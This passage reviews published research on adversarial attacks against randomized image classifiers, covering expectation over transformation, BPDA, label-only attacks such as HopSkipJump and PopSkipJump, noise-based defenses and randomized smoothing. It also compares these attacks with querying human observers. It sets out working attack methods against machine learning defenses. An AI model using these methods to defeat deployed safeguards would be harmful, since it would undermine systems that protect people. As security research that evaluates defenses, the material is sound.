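*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) addresses the related problem of making objects that a classifier will mislabel from any angle and in changing light. Its method, expectation over transformation (EOT), follows the average gradient over many random draws.

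Let t stand for one draw of the randomness, p(t) for its probability, and L(x, t) for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier becomes less confident in the right label for image x. The attacker wants a high loss on average:

J(x) = Σ p(t) L(x, t).

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and the probabilities are constants, so

∇J(x) = Σ p(t) ∇L(x, t).

The gradient of the average loss is therefore the average of the gradients. Each term on the right is an ordinary gradient for a network whose randomness is frozen, and the attacker can estimate their average from a random sample. The algorithm is short:

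1. Draw n fresh samples of the randomness.
2. Run the classifier on the current image under each sample, and compute the gradient of the loss for each run.
3. Average the n gradients.
4. Change the image slightly in the direction of the average, and trim the total change to the allowed size.
5. Repeat from step 1 with new samples.

Drawing new samples each round keeps the search from settling on an image that works only for a few fixed draws, as happened with the 21 patterns.

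The size of n depends on how much the gradients disagree. Suppose the average gradient has length 1 and a single gradient departs from it by a random amount of typical length s. By the same reasoning as for an optimizer's probes, the cosine C between the average of n gradients and the true gradient is about

C = 1 / √(1 + s²/n).

If s is 3, one gradient gives a C of 0.32, ten give 0.73 and 40 give 0.90. The formula does not include the number of possible patterns. In the earlier example of a 100-by-100-pixel image, reaching a C of 0.9 using only answers took about 67,000 answers, even with a noiseless observer.

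Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on 1,000 pictures, which they then randomly rotated, moved, rescaled, brightened or darkened, and covered with noise. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to 96.4% of the random versions. The figure was 83.4% for simulated three-dimensional objects, where each step of the attack averaged across 40 views, at least 8 of them new. They also printed a plastic turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2.

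### The attacks of 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference. They concluded that seven looked strong mainly because they deprived attackers of useful gradients. Attacks designed to get around this defeated six of these completely and one partially, under the conditions each defense's designers had set.

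One warning sign they list is a single-step attack that does better than an iterative one. An iterative attack can do everything a single step can and more, so it should do better unless its gradients are misleading. In every row of the table for random resizing, the single-step attack does better.

With EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the random resizing defense from 32.8% to 0.0%. The 32.8% came from the single-step attack on 21 patterns, which could change each pixel by up to about 3.9% of its range. The EOT attack was limited to 3.1%. It also produced the attacker's chosen label every time, although they counted an attack as successful only if it worked on all ten runs. An image that fools the classifier on 90% of runs would pass that test only 35% of the time.

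Attacking random quilting and variance minimization required a further technique, because quilting and filling in missing pixels provide no usable gradient. Let g be the transformation and f the network that follows it. Both methods return a picture that looks much like the original, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can pretend that a small change to the input passes through g unaltered. The attacker computes g(x) with the real transformation, takes the gradient of f at that point, and applies it directly to x. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors partly cancel over many steps.

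Together, BPDA and EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even for the smallest image changes that Guo and colleagues had considered, where their best defenses had kept more than 60%. The original tests had been much easier because the attackers did not know that a defense existed. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) had already reported a similar difference in networks that label every pixel of a scene. Transforming the picture protected these networks well when the attacker ignored the transformation, but only marginally when the attacker accounted for it.

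### A correction on activation pruning

Averaging seemed to defeat stochastic activation pruning just as easily. Dhillon and colleagues, who proposed the defense, had described how an attacker could average gradients over random draws. They used this mostly for single-step attacks and showed one plot for an iterative attack, which they said took much more computation and was noisier than an attack on an ordinary network. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each of many steps. They reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, fell to 9% when each pixel could change by 1.5% of its range, and to 0% at 3.1%.

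Two years later, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) reported that the attack had been tested on a faulty copy of the defense. The original defense averages the network's output over many runs before choosing a label. Carlini's copy left out this step, so he had to double the number of draws per layer to keep its accuracy on unaltered pictures at about 83%. The copy therefore pruned fewer neurons and was easier to attack.

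When Dhillon and Carlini corrected the copy and averaged its output over 100 runs, the old attack produced the chosen label less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps. Pictures altered to fool the unpruned network produced it 70% of the time, although the attacker had ignored the defense. This suggested that the unpruned network had more useful gradients, so the researchers ran the pruned network forwards but computed the gradient as if no neurons had been pruned, a new use of BPDA. Averaging the pruned network's own gradients had not been enough to defeat activation pruning, but this attack cut accuracy to 0.1%.

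One possible reason is that the derivation of EOT treats the probabilities p(t) as constants. This is correct for random resizing, but in activation pruning a neuron's chance of survival depends on its activity, and therefore on the image. Suppose the attacker's program treats the choice of surviving neurons as fixed and differentiates only their rescaled activity. For a neuron with 1% of the activity in a layer of 100, the average gradient with respect to its activity would then be only 42% of the correct value, or 69% with 200 draws instead of 100, as in the faulty copy. Extra samples cannot remove this error, because it is the same in every average. The gradient of the unpruned network avoids it at this layer, since pruning leaves the neuron's average activity unchanged.

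The correct version averaged 100 runs, so its answers also varied less than the faulty version's. A classifier can therefore be hard to attack with gradients even when its final answers hardly vary.

### When the gradients disagree

In 2019, Raff and colleagues introduced a defense called the barrage of random transforms. It applies several transformations to each picture, such as blurring, cropping, added noise, colour changes and JPEG compression, and chooses their type, order and strength at random. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt the defense and tested it on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten categories. All their attacks on these photographs could change each pixel by up to about 6% of its range.

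They first found that the attack's strength depended on how it computed gradients through the transformations in the backward pass. Raff and colleagues had trained small networks to imitate the transformations and used the gradients of these imitations. An EOT attack of 40 steps using those gradients reduced accuracy from 88% to 52%. Treating the transformations as if they changed nothing during the backward pass reduced it to 36%, and using exact gradients where they existed and imitations for the rest reduced it to 25%. One problem with the imitations was that each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so they could not reproduce a crop that moved pixels much further.

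Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest version they could using only transformations that have gradients, and tuned their strengths automatically. This version averages the network's output over 20 transformed copies of each picture. They attacked it in several ways, usually with ten gradient samples per step.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with EOT | 85% |
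| Ordinary EOT | 71% |
| EOT with the same order of transformations for all samples in a step | 51% |
| New loss and adjusted gradients, without momentum | 51% |
| New momentum method only | 23% |
| New loss, adjusted gradients and new momentum method | 6% |

Ordinary EOT follows the right average gradient, but its individual gradients differ greatly. These attacks use only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, which determines whether to make the pixel brighter or darker. Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much these signs varied between samples, on a scale where 0 means the signs always match and 1 means either sign is equally likely. Ordinary EOT scored 0.97. If all pixels were equally consistent, each would get its more common sign in only about 59% of samples.

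Using one order of transformations for all the samples in a step lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.94, and accuracy fell by about 20 points. This small change in the score doubled the consistent part of the signal, which is 1 minus the score, from 0.03 to 0.06. The gradients agreed more often, but the attacker had to accept some bias because a single order does not represent all orders.

The other improvements had similar aims. Ordinary EOT computes a loss for each transformed copy and averages the losses. The new attack first averages the network's raw scores for each label, then uses the difference between the highest wrong score and the right one as its loss. It also gives more weight to gradients that pass through shortcut connections, which skip some of the network's layers, because those gradients agree more between draws. Finally, it uses momentum, which adds part of the previous steps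 to the current one so that recurring directions build up and accidental ones cancel. It combines several momentum terms that discount earlier steps at different rates.

For a smooth problem with a single optimum, the theoretical bound on the error after T steps is of order 1/T + σ/√T, where σ is the standard deviation of the gradient estimate. When the second term dominates, the bound depends on the total number of gradients computed, regardless of how the attacker divides them between steps and samples per step.

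A neural network does not meet these assumptions, and in the experiments extra steps helped the attack more than extra samples did. With the new loss and adjusted gradients, increasing the samples per step from 5 to 20 reduced the classifier's accuracy under attack from 67% to 60% after 200 steps. Increasing the steps from 200 to 800, with 10 samples per step, reduced it from 64% to 52%. With ordinary EOT, increasing the samples from 5 to 20 did not help. The full attack kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, which required over 10,000 gradients per picture.

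AutoAttack probably did badly because it usually stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake. This saves time with an ordinary network, which will repeat the mistake. A randomized classifier may be wrong only on that random draw, so a better attack would continue until the classifier was wrong on most draws.

The advantage of the full attack also varied with the images. On CIFAR-10, ordinary EOT reduced the accuracy of a tuned defense from 81% to 34%, and the full attack reduced it only slightly further, to 30%.

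In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) attacked the original barrage on CIFAR-10, including its transformations that have no gradient. Their attack combined EOT with momentum and took ten steps, with ten samples per step. It reduced accuracy to 3.4% when the defense applied one transformation to each picture, 15.0% when it applied five, and 43.5% when it applied ten. Against ten transformations, two attacks that did not average over draws left accuracy at about 60% and 71%.

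The 43.5% may reflect the limits of the attack more than the strength of the defense. Rathbun and colleagues limited the attack to ten steps because it required so much computation, so it used only 100 gradients per picture. The full attack on the tuned defense was still improving after many times that number. The two experiments used different pictures and transformations, but an attack that stops so early gives only an upper limit on how well the defense would hold.

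### Defenses that clean the picture in many steps

Gradients also take a lot of computing when a defense runs a long calculation before it classifies. PixelDefend, one of the defenses from the 2018 conference, uses a model of natural images to replace each picture with a more probable one nearby. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and thought a complete gradient attack impractical, because gradients fade over such a long calculation and require so much computing. Athalye and colleagues replaced the exact backward pass with an approximate one, and accuracy fell to 9%. The same approach succeeded only 45% of the time against Defense-GAN, which replaces each picture with the closest one that an image generator can produce.

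Unlike PixelDefend, some defenses combine a long calculation with randomness. One such defense, Trash is Treasure, alters each incoming picture by running an attack against one network, then passes the result to another network for classification. Earlier EOT attacks had succeeded against it at most 20% of the time. When Rathbun and colleagues added momentum to the attack, the defense's accuracy fell to 8.6% in one version and 26.2% in another.

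Diffusion-based purification has the same structure. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. The defense adds Gaussian noise to the input image to mask any adversarial change, then uses the model to remove the noise in many small steps, often adding a little fresh noise at each step. A classifier then labels the result.

In principle, EOT applies to this defense unchanged. One draw t is the complete list of random numbers used in a run. If the attacker records them, the run becomes a fixed calculation with an ordinary gradient. The difficulty is the amount of computation. With 100 cleaning steps, ten draws per attack step and 200 attack steps, the attacker must run the model forwards and backwards 200,000 times for each picture. The computer must also store the intermediate results of every cleaning step or recalculate them on the way back.

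An evaluator can save time by using fewer draws, fewer attack steps or an approximate backward pass. In the experiments on the barrage, each of these choices could make a defense look stronger than it was. A high accuracy for diffusion-based purification is therefore convincing only if it stays high when the evaluator uses more draws, more attack steps and exact gradients.

### What the attacker needed

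Athalye and colleagues gave their attackers the network, its weights and the distribution of the randomness, but not the particular draw the classifier would use next. The attacks depended on all three advantages. They note that quilting may be a stronger defense against someone who does not know exactly how it works, since that attacker would average over the wrong set of classifiers.

An experimenter would not need to know the distribution of a person's internal noise, because each time the person sees a picture, the noise is drawn from the real distribution. But someone attacking a classifier can also compute a gradient through each draw, or a good enough substitute, which is impossible with a person.

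The attacker could also run the classifier as often as necessary. Athalye and colleagues consider it artificial to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps, because a defense is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. With a person, however, the number of showings really is limited. In the earlier example of a 10,000-pixel image and a 10-point shift, 10,000 showings would take more than five hours and give a single estimate of the gradient, with a C of about 0.2.

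## Randomized classifiers that reveal only their answers

The closest equivalent in computing to a human observer is a randomized classifier that returns only a label. Some researchers found that randomness gives such a classifier almost no protection against attack, while others found that a little noise stops most attacks.

### HopSkipJump

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) extends the Boundary Attack with a way to estimate gradients from labels alone, which makes much better use of each query. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) tested both attacks on a noiseless network for CIFAR-10. With 2,000 queries per picture, the Boundary Attack succeeded on 36% of pictures and HopSkipJump on 86%.

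According to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of recent attacks, HopSkipJump starts by adding random noise to the original picture until the classifier changes its label. It then repeats three steps:

1. Find the border. The optimizer repeatedly halves the line between the mislabelled picture and the original until the remaining interval is tiny.
2. Estimate the gradient. It shows probes in random directions around the border point and sums them, weighted by the answers.
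3. Take a step. It moves along the estimated gradient, further into the region with the wrong label. If the new picture gets the original label back, it halves the step until the label is wrong again.

The next border search brings the picture back towards the original, usually closer than before. Later rounds use shorter steps and more probes.

The border search is sensitive to noise. It stops when the interval has shrunk to d^(−3/2) of the distance to the original, where d is the number of pixel values. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, this takes about 15 halvings. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, all 15 are right only 46% of the time.

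Suppose the original picture shows a cat. Let t be the position on the line, from 0 at the mislabelled picture to 1 at the original, with the border at 0.7. At the first midpoint, 0.5, the right answer is "not cat". If the classifier answers "cat" by mistake, the search keeps the half from 0 to 0.5, which doesn't contain the border. If the classifier makes no more mistakes, it answers "not cat" at every later midpoint, and the search ends at 0.5.

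The gradient estimate then fails too, because HopSkipJump's probes are only 1/d as long as the distance to the original, and none of them comes near the border. They all return the same answer, so their sum points in a random direction. If the classifier instead makes a mistake on the other side of the border and answers "not cat" at 0.75, the search ends there, with a picture that normally gets its original label.

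### PopSkipJump

PopSkipJump, the attack that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues designed for noisy classifiers, replaces the border search with one that expects some wrong answers. It assumes that the probability of "cat" along the line follows an S-shaped curve:

P("cat") = ε + (1 − 2ε) / (1 + e^(−4s(t − z))).

Here z is the position of the border, s is the steepness of the curve, and ε is the rate of errors that occur even far from the border. The curve closely resembles a psychometric function, with ε corresponding to the lapse rate.

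The optimizer starts with a grid of possible values for z, s and ε, all equally probable. It calculates which picture on the line would provide the most information about them, queries that picture, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. Suppose the border is equally likely to be at 0.3 or 0.7, the curve is very steep, and 5% of answers are wrong. A "cat" answer at 0.5 raises the probability of 0.3 to 95%. A "not cat" answer to the same picture brings it back to 50%. A wrong answer therefore makes the optimizer use extra queries, but doesn't permanently exclude the half of the line that contains the border. Psychologists' adaptive procedures, such as QUEST, search for a threshold in much the same way.

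The search also measures the noise, which determines how many probes the optimizer needs. PopSkipJump first works out how accurate HopSkipJump's gradient estimate would be on a noiseless classifier. It then puts its estimates of z, s and ε into the sample-size formula to calculate how many probes would give the same accuracy despite the noise.

The formula also determines when to stop looking for the border. Knowing the border more precisely reduces the number of probes needed, but each further query helps less. Every ten queries or so, the optimizer recalculates the number of probes needed and stops searching once ten more queries would save no more than ten probes. If the classifier is noiseless, the procedure becomes an ordinary binary search with the usual number of probes.

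PopSkipJump also uses much larger probes than HopSkipJump. Their length is √d/100 times the distance to the original, about 200 times HopSkipJump's on MNIST. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues first tested larger probes on noiseless networks and chose one of the largest sizes that did not noticeably change the results.

### What a few wrong answers do

To test the attacks on MNIST, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced a fixed percentage of the classifier's answers with random wrong labels. The table shows the median root-mean-square change per pixel that each attack needed to reach the border. The figures in brackets compare each attack's number of queries with PopSkipJump's at the same noise level.

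| Wrong answers | PopSkipJump | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 (1×) | 0.006 (0.90×) | 0.005 (2.70×) |
| 5% | 0.006 (1×) | 0.022 (0.74×) | 0.007 (2.35×) |
| 10% | 0.006 (1×) | 0.036 (0.73×) | 0.013 (2.27×) |

When 5% of the classifier's answers were wrong, HopSkipJump's changes were almost four times as large as without noise. Taking the majority of three answers nearly solved the problem, but required more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump. When 10% were wrong, a majority of three was no longer enough.

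The length of the border search helps explain why. If individual answers are wrong 5% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 0.7% of the time, and about one in ten 15-step searches contains an error. If individual answers are wrong 10% of the time, those figures rise to 2.8% and about one in three.

Random wrong labels are a mild form of noise, because they are equally common at the border and far from it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested four kinds of noise that make answers less reliable near the border. They sampled labels according to the network's confidence, switched off random neurons, added Gaussian noise to the picture, or cropped and resized it at random. The tests used 500 pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

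After 32 rounds, PopSkipJump's changes were about as small as HopSkipJump's were on the same network without noise. In a smaller test with randomly drawn labels, PopSkipJump's changes were also about as small as those made by attacks that used the network's true gradients. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the randomized defenses they tested offer "almost no extra robustness" against attacks that use only the classifier's answers.

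The attack needed many queries to do this, and at high noise levels one picture could take a million. A graphics processor answers that many in about a minute for MNIST and a few minutes for CIFAR-10. A person taking two seconds per query would need more than 550 hours.

When HopSkipJump repeated each query and took a majority vote, it needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump to achieve the same result, even with little noise. This surprised Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who traced it to HopSkipJump's tiny probes. With probes as large as PopSkipJump's, the majority-vote version improved dramatically but still needed many more queries. Much of PopSkipJump's advantage therefore came from its larger probes rather than its statistics.

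### Defenses that add a little noise

Byun and colleagues drew a much more favourable conclusion about noise. Their defense adds fresh Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 1% of the pixel range, to every picture before the network classifies it. On CIFAR-10, the noise lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures only from 91.3% to 90.6%. After 10,000 queries, it cut HopSkipJump's success rate from 89% to 23% and the Boundary Attack's from 85% to 20%. An attack succeeded if it found a mislabelled picture within a Euclidean distance of 1.0 from the original.

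Such weak noise can have a large effect because these attacks query pictures near the border. The noise changed the label of an unaltered picture on about 2% of showings, but it changed about 19% of the answers to HopSkipJump's queries.

Byun and colleagues also let the attacker repeat every query and take the majority answer. The next table gives HopSkipJump's success rate by total number of queries.

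| Total queries | No repeats | 5 repeats | 10 repeats | 20 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% | – | – |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% | 27.3% | – |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | – | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | – | – | 46.6% |

With 10,000 queries, repeating queries wasted too many of them. But without repeats, the attack almost stopped improving after 50,000 queries, while with 20 repeats it was still improving at 200,000.

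Byun and colleagues noticed that repeating increased the proportion of individual answers that the noise changed, to 41% with 20 repeats. They took this as evidence that averaging has limited value, but the higher figure is more likely a sign that voting worked. A search that stays close to the border should receive many changed answers, because noise there pushes the picture across about half the time. In the long search without repeats, the proportion was only 12%, probably because the search had drifted away from the border.

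They also argue that averaging over the noise cannot recover the output of the noiseless network. If the output were the sum of the d squared pixel values, noise with standard deviation σ would raise its average by dσ², however many times the attacker repeated the query. This is correct, but the attacker does not need the noiseless output, because an attack succeeds if it changes the usual answer of the noisy classifier actually in use. In this example, the noise also raises the average output by the same amount for every image, so it does not change the gradient of that average.

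Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, added the noise to the network's scores instead of the picture. This noise can affect an attack that sees only labels when the two highest scores are close enough for it to reverse their order. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one such attack succeeded 90% of the time without noise, 45% with noise of standard deviation 0.001, and 21% with 0.01. Normal accuracy hardly changed with noise of up to 0.02. But Aithal and Li report that label-only attacks were already inefficient without noise, needing more than 2.5 million queries for one picture.

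### The limits of averaging in theory

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) tried to work out how much an attacker can gain by repeating queries. Their defense also adds Gaussian noise to each picture. Their analysis assumes that the attacker sees scores, not only labels.

Let f be the score that the attacker wants to lower, v the standard deviation of the defense's noise, and m the size of the attacker's probes. The attacker compares the score at a probe with the score at the starting picture:

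[f(x + mu + vw₁) − f(x + vw₂)] / m.

Here u is the probe's random direction, and w₁ and w₂ are fresh draws of noise. The useful part of the difference in score grows with m, and the random part grows with v. The ratio v/m therefore indicates how badly the noise hides the effect of the probe.

Suppose the attacker repeats each comparison M times and averages the results. Qin and colleagues prove an upper limit on the attacker's error. The part of this limit that comes from the gradient estimates has the form

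c₁(1/2 + 2v²/(m²M)) + c₂v²/m + c₃(v⁴/m²)(M + 1)/(2M),

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ depend on the number of pixels and the smoothness of the network. Repeating reduces the term with v²/(m²M) in proportion to M, so ten repeats cut it to a tenth. The last term shrinks much less. Ten repeats reduce it by 45%, and even unlimited repeats only halve it. Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has a limited effect, especially when v/m is large.

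The theorem does not prove this, however, because it gives only an upper limit on the attacker's error, and the actual error could be smaller. With unlimited repeats, the attacker would know the noisy classifier's average score at every point. This average is a fixed function no steeper than the original, so the attacker would face no randomness, whatever the ratio v/m. The remaining v⁴/m² term probably comes from a loose step in the proof, not a real obstacle.

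### Repeated queries in practice

Qin and colleagues found that whether repeating helps depends on the attack. They set v to 0.02 and gave seven attacks a limit of 10,000 queries. Ten repeats made six of the seven more successful on CIFAR-10, but only four on ImageNet.

The Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, gained the most from repeats. With ten repeats, its failure rate fell from 30% to 12% on CIFAR-10 and from 35% to 17% on ImageNet. NES, which estimates gradients from score differences, did slightly worse on ImageNet with ten repeats, as its failure rate rose from 76% to 78%. When Qin and colleagues also gave NES ten times as many queries, its failure rate fell only to 69%.

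Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, added noise to the outputs of a network's hidden layers. Their analysis also found that the defense works best when its noise is large compared with the attacker's probes. The noise's effect further depends on how sensitive the score is to the hidden features relative to the pixels. This relative sensitivity increased when they moved pictures towards the border, so the noise had more effect as the attack progressed.

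They tested the defense with five and ten repeats, again using attacks with access to scores. The table shows ResNet-50's remaining accuracy on CIFAR-10. With this noise, the model was about 95% accurate on unaltered pictures. The SignHunter attack estimates only whether to make each pixel brighter or darker.

| Repeats of each query | Total queries | Square Attack | SignHunter | NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
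| None | 1,000 | 54.5% | 35.1% | 91.8% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 45.1% | 17.3% | 93.8% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 37.3% | 21.5% | 94.0% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 90.8% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 21.1% | 11.3% | 90.4% |

The Square Attack benefited from repeating queries even when the total number of queries stayed the same. In another test by Nguyen and colleagues, with slightly weaker noise, the attack used 10,000 queries and left accuracy at 52.8% without repeats and 21.1% when it repeated each query ten times. NES did worse with repeats, leaving accuracy at 86.2% without them and 90.4% when it repeated each query ten times.

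As with an optimizer working on a person, new probes improve a gradient estimate more than repeats do. Repeats help an attack that decides whether to keep a single change, because that decision needs a reliable comparison. Bandit, a second gradient method in Qin and colleagues' tests, also did better with repeats, so the advantage of new probes does not hold for every gradient method.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested label-only attacks that don't repeat queries. Without a defense, the SignFlip attack reduced the accuracy of VGG-19 to 6%. Accuracy under attack was 77% with noise in the hidden layers and 86% with noise in the image. The noise therefore disrupts an attack that treats every answer as correct, but these results don't establish how well it would resist an attack like PopSkipJump.

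### Why the conclusions differ

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues let their attack use as many queries as it needed, up to about a million. Qin and colleagues stopped at 10,000 in most tests, and Byun and colleagues usually at 10,000 or 20,000. Both conclusions can be right, because noise can stop an attack limited to 10,000 queries without stopping one allowed a million. For an attack on a person, the lower limits are the realistic ones, since the 200,000 queries in Byun and colleagues' longest test would take 111 hours.

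Probe size explains much of the rest. Byun and colleagues' noise has a Euclidean length of about 0.55 on a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 pixel values. When the altered picture is 1.0 away from the unaltered one, HopSkipJump's original rule sets the probe length to 1/3,072, or about 0.0003. If the border is roughly flat, the noise ratio k is then about 1,700, and the noise multiplies the number of probes needed by 1 + k², or nearly three million. PopSkipJump's rule sets the probe length to 0.55, so k is about 1 and the noise only doubles the number of probes.

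The defenders knew that larger probes help the attacker. Qin and colleagues found that NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10 when the noise and the probes were both of size 0.01. They also found that probes can be too large. On ImageNet, increasing the probe size m from 0.01 to 0.05 made the estimates less accurate and raised the failure rate of NES from 5% to 23%.

But their test of repeated queries used NES probes of only 0.001, a twentieth of the defense's noise. In a separate comparison on another network for CIFAR-10, they chose the best probe size and number of repeats for each attack. NES failed on only 5% of pictures, although some other attacks still failed on about half or more. When Qin and colleagues also trained the network to tolerate noise and raised v to 0.05, the failure rate of NES rose to 52%. A defender can therefore respond to larger probes by adding more noise, as long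 as the classifier can still recognize ordinary pictures.

The researchers also measured success differently. Byun and colleagues counted the pictures on which an attack succeeded within fixed limits on distance and queries. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured the distance from the original picture to the border in the direction the attack had found. To do this, they used the network's internals to place each altered picture exactly on the border, where the original label and the wrong one are equally probable.

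A picture on the border gets the wrong label only about half the times it is shown, so an attacker who wants a reliable error has to change it further. In the observer model, the evidence must be 1.28 times s_int beyond the border for 90% of answers to be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues use something closer to a majority criterion, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier's average output favours a wrong label.

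An optimizer that queries a person could adopt PopSkipJump's large probes and its tolerance for wrong answers. PopSkipJump's border search may be harder to use with people, because it shows many blends of the same two pictures, often in nearly the same proportions. If the person remembers and repeats earlier answers, the optimizer will underestimate the noise and stop searching too soon.

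## Noise that hides a weakness and noise that removes it

With enough answers, an optimizer can accurately estimate how often the observer gives each answer to each picture, so the randomness no longer hinders it. Its ability to mislead the observer then depends on whether the observer's average response has weaknesses. Noise can remove some of these weaknesses, but only if it enters early enough in the observer's processing.

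### Pockets of error

Suppose an optimizer can change a picture of a cat in only one way, by an amount x. Without noise, the observer answers "cat" for every x except in two pockets, one 0.2 wide and the other 2 wide. The evidence for "cat", g(x), is +1 outside the pockets and −1 inside them. Early noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5, shifts x before the observer evaluates the picture. Late noise, with a standard deviation of 2, shifts g(x). The table shows how often the observer answers "cat".

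| Picture | No noise | Early noise | Late noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from both pockets | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| Middle of the narrow pocket | 0% | 84% | 31% |
| Middle of the wide pocket | 0% | 5% | 31% |

Late noise leaves the majority answer wrong in both pockets. The rate of "cat" answers is Φ(g(x)/s_int), and its gradient is the gradient of g(x) times a positive number. Late noise therefore flattens the slope but doesn't change the optimizer's best direction. If the late noise had a standard deviation of 10, the observer would still answer "cat" on only 46% of showings in the pockets. Confirming that the majority was wrong would take about 1,200 answers.

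Early noise removes the narrow pocket but not the wide one. It usually moves a picture in the narrow pocket back out before the observer evaluates it, so the majority answer is right and collecting more answers won't reveal an error. In one dimension, early noise removes a pocket only if the pocket is narrower than about 1.35 standard deviations of the noise.

Early noise can remove much wider pockets when an image has many dimensions, because it only has to push the picture out of the pocket in one of them. If a pocket is four standard deviations of the noise wide, a picture at its center stays inside 95% of the time in one dimension, but only 1% of the time if the pocket has that width in each of 100 dimensions.

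Early noise does not help where the border between two labels is straight, because it makes answers near the border less reliable without moving the border. Early and late noise then have the same effect on the answers, so an experimenter could not tell them apart. Early noise can also remove a narrow pocket of right answers, which makes the observer less accurate.

### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) studies a defense that uses this blurring deliberately. The defense adds fresh Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Others had already proposed the method, but Cohen and colleagues proved the strongest possible guarantee for it.

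Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, and p the proportion of noisy copies that the classifier labels "cat". With two possible labels and p above one half, the majority answer stays "cat" for every change to the picture with a Euclidean length below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, R is 0.64.

The proof looks for the worst case. Among all classifiers that label a proportion p of the noisy copies "cat", one loses the most "cat" answers when the picture moves by a given change δ. That classifier has a straight border at right angles to δ. After the change, it labels a proportion

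Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ)

of the copies "cat", where |δ| is the length of the change. This stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than R. Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the guarantee needs no knowledge of how the classifier works. An attacker who averages over the noise perfectly cannot get around it, because it is a guarantee about the average.

The guarantee comes with lower accuracy. On ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 49% of pictures had a correct label guaranteed against changes up to a length of 0.5. With σ = 1, it labelled 44% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 12% had a correct label guaranteed against changes up to a length of 3. For scale, a change of length 1 could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255. Noise with σ = 0.25 is about 200 times as long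 as a change of length 0.5, so Cohen and colleagues had to train the network on noisy pictures for it to recognize them.

Weak noise guarantees very little. Byun and colleagues tested a defense against HopSkipJump that added noise with σ = 0.01. For a picture that keeps its label on 98% of showings, this gives an R of about 0.02, while they allowed attacks to move the picture by up to 1.0. R is only a lower limit, but the defense probably worked mostly by disrupting the optimizer's search.

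The theorem also applies to classifiers that are random themselves, so an experimenter could in principle use it on a person. Suppose a person sees 100 copies of a picture, each with fresh grain, and calls every one a cat. If the answers are independent, the experimenter can be 95% confident that the true rate of "cat" answers is above 97%. The person's majority answer would then stay the same under any change to the picture shorter than about 1.9σ. This guarantee would cover only their answers to grainy pictures, not their answers to the clean original. Even if every answer is "cat", extending the guarantee to 4σ with 99.9% confidence would take about 100,000 copies, or 55 hours of answering.

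### Defenses that repeat their noise

If a classifier's protection comes from blurring, it should not matter much whether the attacker can predict the noise. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues tested this in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). They made three randomized defenses reuse the same noise for every input, then ran the same gradient attacks on the fixed and random versions, using CIFAR-10 pictures.

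For randomized smoothing, the fixed and random versions were equally robust once each prediction combined about five noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues had used 100. The second defense adds noise to a picture and then adjusts it until a model of natural images assigns it a higher probability. Its fixed and random versions were almost equally robust at all four distances tested.

The third defense, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model to clean the picture. Its accuracy under attack was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise. With three patterns, it did as well as with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness of all three defenses comes mostly from averaging or cleaning the picture, not from randomness.

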